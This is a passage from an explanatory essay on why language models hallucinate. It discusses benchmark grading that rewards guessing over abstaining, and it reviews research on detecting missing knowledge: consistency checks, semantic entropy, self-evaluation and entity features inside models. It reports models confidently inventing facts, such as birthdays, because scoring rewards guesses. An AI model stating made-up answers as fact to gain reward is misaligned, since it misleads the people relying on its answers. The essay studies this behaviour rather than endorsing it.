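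Other parts of the index still use binary grading. HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, has a weight of 10% and gives no credit for abstaining. A legal test outside the index has a harsher penalty for hallucination than any discussed so far. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### Are benchmarks to blame?

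Base models produce false birthdays before anyone has scored them on a benchmark, so a scoring rule that rewards guessing is not necessarily the reason models guess. Kalai and colleagues trace those errors to pretraining. They blame benchmarks only for the fact that models still guess after the later training that should reduce it.

Even this narrower claim has a problem with arbitrary facts. Guessing strangers' birthdays raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for a developer to notice on a leaderboard. The incentive to guess is much stronger on multiple-choice tests and on half-known facts, like those that gave GPT-5-mini an extra 5.8 points. A model could plausibly learn to guess on those questions and then guess birthdays too, but Kalai and colleagues do not test this.

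Developers can also set their own rewards, regardless of how public tests are graded. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA blank when nearly all the leading benchmarks gave no credit for leaving a question blank. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues would reply that such a model looks worse than o4-mini on the headline score, and that these scores influence which data, designs and training methods developers keep. Binary grading therefore puts honest models at a disadvantage, but a company can choose to accept that.

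Tests designed to detect hallucination have existed for years, but Kalai and colleagues think a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that punish abstaining. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. The Intelligence Index has partly done so, and the results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra guesses much less than its predecessor, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 guess more than theirs. The models' developers changed many other things at the same time, so these cases don't show what effect the scoring had.

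Search tools and larger models may reduce the problem, but they won't eliminate it. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 79% in about a year, which is some reason to expect it to approach 100%. But some birthdays are not recorded anywhere a model could look, and on those questions guessing will still score better on accuracy than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a problem with open rubrics: users rarely say how much harm a mistake would do. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous, especially if it is too high. A model that abstains properly when told that errors lose 3 points may still guess when a user asks a question without mentioning a penalty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew.

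## Whether a model can recognise the questions it cannot answer

Most people cannot name a stranger's birthday, but they know they can't. The argument about arbitrary facts shows only that a model cannot pick the right date, not that it cannot recognise that it has no basis for picking one. If the training text leaves out Dan's birthday, the date is independent of everything the model learned, so the model has no basis for favouring it. But training can leave traces in the model of whether the text mentioned his birthday at all.

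The training method in the proof about singletons already relies on this second ability. It repeats the answers in the training text and guesses on the other questions, so it has to keep track of which questions the text answered. If it abstained on all the others, it would make no errors, but it would no longer be calibrated, since the source does answer some of those questions.

In OpenAI's explainer, Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a weaker model to recognise its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate its chance of being right on each one.

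### Comparing repeated answers

A model that spreads its probability over many dates rarely gives the same date twice, so disagreement between its answers is a sign that it is guessing. Suppose it gives m candidates the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_m. Two independent draws both land on candidate i with probability q_i², so they agree with probability

q₁² + q₂² + … + q_m².

If all m possible answers are equally probable, the chance that two answers match is 1/m, which is 25% for four options and 0.3% for a birthday. Unequal probabilities raise that chance. A model that gives 15 June a probability of 90% for every stranger gives matching answers about 81% of the time, and one that always says 15 June does so every time. Both are still wrong for 364 strangers in 365, so the check fails to detect guessing when a model always guesses the same wrong date, or when the software always takes the most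 probable word.

Suppose a system answers only when two draws agree. If the model has no information about the right answer, the system gives a wrong one with probability

(1 − 1/m)(q₁² + q₂² + … + q_m²).

When all answers are equally likely, requiring two draws to agree lowers the error rate from 75% to 19% on four-option questions and from 99.7% to 0.3% on birthdays. Requiring four draws to agree would lower the four-option rate to about 1%. But a stricter check also discards more right answers. If the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, two draws are both right 81% of the time and four are all right only 66% of the time. The two-draw check that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models likewise reduced accuracy as well as errors.

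Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers instead of two. A language model or a similar tool sorts them into groups by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If a share p_j of the probability falls in group j, the semantic entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The semantic entropy of ten sampled answers is zero if they all mean the same thing and 2.3 if they all mean different things. Ten random guesses at a stranger's birthday would all be different 88% of the time, so the question would usually get the highest possible score.

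The researchers tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic word problems. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy that treats different wordings as different answers averaged 0.691.

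A score of 0.79 still means that a right answer looks more doubtful than a wrong one about a fifth of the time. Some of the missed errors are ones the model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text, which the method isn't designed to catch. The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

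A second experiment was closer to the birthday problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but not much else about them online, and labelled 150 of the claims in them as true or false. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer and put them to GPT-4 again. Checking whether the answers were consistent identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

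### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed a base model with 52 billion parameters one of its own answers and had it choose between "True" and "False". This resembles the Is-It-Valid test, but half the examples in that test are right, so a model with no information should give each a 50% chance. For an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday, the model's own guess is right only once in 365 times, so it should give that guess a 0.3% chance. It can do this for any date it produces without knowing which date is right.

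Without worked examples, the model's estimates were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, they were reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were much more accurate than its answers overall. Showing it five of its own answers to the same question also helped on short questions, presumably because this reveals whether the answers disagree.

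In a related test on the MMLU exam, the researchers replaced the last of the four options with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, and the model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 20 worked examples did not fix the problem. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but to choose "none of the above" it must judge that every other option is wrong.

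Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC for separating the questions the 52-billion-parameter model usually gets right from those it doesn't.

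| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ability carried over only partly from trivia to other tasks. On the last-word task, the model trained on trivia gave low estimates to everything.

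High scores may also reflect knowledge of which questions are hard for everyone, rather than self-knowledge. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. For strangers' birthdays, knowing which questions are generally hard would be enough, since a question about someone nobody has written about is hard for every model. A model can also correctly predict that it will succeed without having stored the answer. If asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100, it would usually succeed by picking at random, because about three quarters of those numbers are composite.

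### Familiar and unfamiliar names

These methods rely on a model's outputs or on extra training. Other researchers have looked inside the network for signs of missing knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

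In the middle layers, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The basketball player LeBron James activated the first feature, while an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", activated the second.

The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model made up an answer to the question about Wilson Brown, which it had previously declined to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

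Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Apparently, pretraining produced a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and the model learned in further training to use that signal to decline questions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to have a similar mechanism. The company was surprised to find that Claude declines to answer by default. Features for known names suppress this default, sometimes incorrectly, according to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*. A review of the study gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact the user wants.

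Kalai's birthday could easily be a question of this kind. A model may have been trained on dozens of his papers without ever seeing the date, so a signal that tracks only whether the name is familiar would wrongly suggest that the model can answer. A model can also recognise a name and get the fact wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the model placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, even though its features for known names worked as usual.

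*HalluSAE* (2026) looks for features linked to errors rather than to names. It associates two features with substituted numbers and two others with one name replacing another. It reports that such features generalise better to new subjects than raw network activity does. A detector based on them might catch errors about familiar people, but a feature that marks typical mistakes does not necessarily show that the model lacks the fact.

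### Training a model to abstain

A signal inside the model is useful only if it changes the answer. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, adding examples of refusals to the further training improved factuality. The examples have to match what the model has stored. Teaching it to decline questions it could have answered makes it less useful, and teaching it to answer questions it has no information about may train it to guess. Labels based on how often the model's own answers are right, like those of Kadavath and colleagues, would help a developer avoid both mistakes.

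A 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and co-authors, which Kalai and colleagues cite, provides some evidence for the second danger. In the study, training a model on new facts at first reduced hallucination but later increased it.

GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions but scored within five points of o4-mini, which answered nearly all of them. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't test any particular training method.

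A model that recognises most of the questions it cannot answer will still get some wrong. Suppose it has stored the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions about birthdays. It abstains on 90% of the questions it cannot answer, but also on 10% of those it can. It then gives 450 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so about one answer in ten is wrong. If it has stored only 100 of the answers, the same abstention rates produce 90 right answers and about 90 wrong ones, so about half are wrong. To keep the share of wrong answers the same, recognition therefore has to be more reliable for obscure subjects, where the model has stored fewer answers, than for popular ones.

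A model that is unsure of someone's birthday can give a less precise answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that it could say "sometime in autumn" rather than "September 30". They use the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful response that meets a stated level of confidence. For a complete stranger, though, the model would have to guess even the season, with about a one in four chance of being right.

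### Wrong answers when the right one can be recovered

Models sometimes answer wrongly for reasons other than a missing fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 short factual questions each. When the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice (ignoring tokens such as punctuation), they checked whether they could still detect it in the middle layers. They counted it as detected if it scored higher than every decoy in a set of up to eight, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type.

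The simplest decoding method detected the right token in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A probe trained for the purpose detected it in 27% to 31%. If the right token were no different from eight decoys, it would come first one time in nine, or 11%. A control probe trained on random labels scored close to that, at 10% to 15%. The decoding methods often disagreed about which questions passed, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

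When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's support in the final layer to the level typical of the model's successes, it became the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size almost never had this effect. This doesn't show that the model had stored 83% to 92% of the answers, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and it worked just as well on failures where they had not detected the answer. Even with the right first token, the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the failures.

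Rephrasing gives better evidence that a fact is stored. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format produced the right answer and another did not, although the question itself was the same. When the researchers copied the internal activity from the successful version into the later layers of the failed one, the right first token came out on top in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a successful version of a different question did so in at most 12%. (These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which corrects an error in how the original measured the final layer.)

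The account of facts without a pattern does not cover cases like these. If a birthday is missing from the training text, a probe should detect the right date no more often than chance, and no rephrasing should reliably produce it. If a probe does better than chance, the network must contain some information about the answer, though it may be only a clue. For example, a Polish surname makes Warsaw a more likely birthplace than Lima, and a probe could use that even if the model had never stored where the person was born.

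Kalai and colleagues would class failures to use stored facts as poor-model errors. These failures also call for a different remedy from missing facts. A model that abstains on a stranger's birthday gives up a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but if it abstains on a stored fact, it may lose an answer that a different wording would have produced.

### Guessing and knowing that one is guessing

Scott Alexander's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten) compares these errors to a student's guesses in an exam. A student who has no idea who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona could write "John Smith", since a tiny chance of a point is better than none. Most students would be too embarrassed to do this, but a model has no shame. *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post recommending Alexander's, adds that "hallucination" suggests something nobody is responsible for,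 whereas people are responsible for their guesses.

The comparison fits birthdays well, but Alexander is only partly right that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. That describes reinforcement learning with binary grading. In pretraining, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten objects, the model assigns a probability to every word instead of choosing one, and the log loss penalises probability placed on wrong words. The guessing happens only when the software draws an answer from those probabilities.

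Alexander also claims that the model knows it is guessing, because researchers have seen features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. Another commenter replies that a difference inside the model doesn't necessarily mean it knows. Brain scans can distinguish true memories from false ones even when people are equally convinced of both. The commenter prefers the term "confabulation", which psychologists use for false accounts that people give sincerely.

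The experiments on names support a view between these positions. Gemma 2 has a signal that separates unfamiliar names from familiar ones, and the signal affects whether the model declines to answer. When the researchers changed the signal, the model's behaviour changed too, so the experiments show more than the brain scans do. Having this signal is different from deception, which would require the model to withhold a better answer. Some models sometimes know that they are guessing, if knowing means having such a signal and being able to act on it. The experiments don't show whether models are aware of guessing.

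A model can make errors without guessing. If it consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, it has high confidence in a wrong answer, and neither its familiarity with the name nor the consistency of its answers reveals the error.

### What "inevitable" means

If a model could recognise every question it couldn't answer, it could avoid errors by abstaining. Yet several writers have called hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues cite a *Scientific American* article by Lauren Leffer, headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and co-authors.

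Xu and co-authors count any difference between a model's output and the right output as a hallucination, so "I don't know" is a hallucination if the question has an answer. Their proof uses a standard method from the theory of computation. They number all the possible models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the questions the same way. They then define a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question in that world. They call hallucination "inevitable" in the sense that no model can answer every possible question correctly.

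Kalai and colleagues reply that their combination of a database and a calculator never errs, because it abstains on anything outside its range and they count abstaining as valid. They use "not inevitable" to mean that a model can avoid stating falsehoods, but they agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine.

The two claims are compatible because only one side counts an abstention as a failure. Neither settles whether a model that answers a wide range of questions can avoid errors in practice. The database works because a program can check exactly whether it contains an entry. A neural network has no list of entries to check, and the signals researchers have found in it are informative but far from exact.

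### What search adds

A search tool can supply the missing fact. If a public register gives Dan's birthday, the tool can put the entry into the prompt, and the model only has to copy the date. The answer then follows from the prompt, as "her mind" follows from "She" for a model that can read the whole sentence. The system can also use a signal of missing knowledge to decide when to search.

Models can also use what a search returns. Kadavath and colleagues found that their model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly rose when the prompt included a relevant source, although they had trained it only on questions without sources. In medicine, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends having models compose answers from an approved set of documents, partly because this makes it safer to refuse when the documents contain no evidence.

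Search doesn't help with errors that have other causes, such as miscounted letters. It can also return the wrong material, such as a page about another person with the same name. And some birthdays aren't in any source a search tool can reach. If search finds the dates for 90% of the strangers users ask about and the model guesses the rest, nearly 10% of its answers will still be wrong. The model could avoid most of these errors by abstaining whenever search finds nothing.
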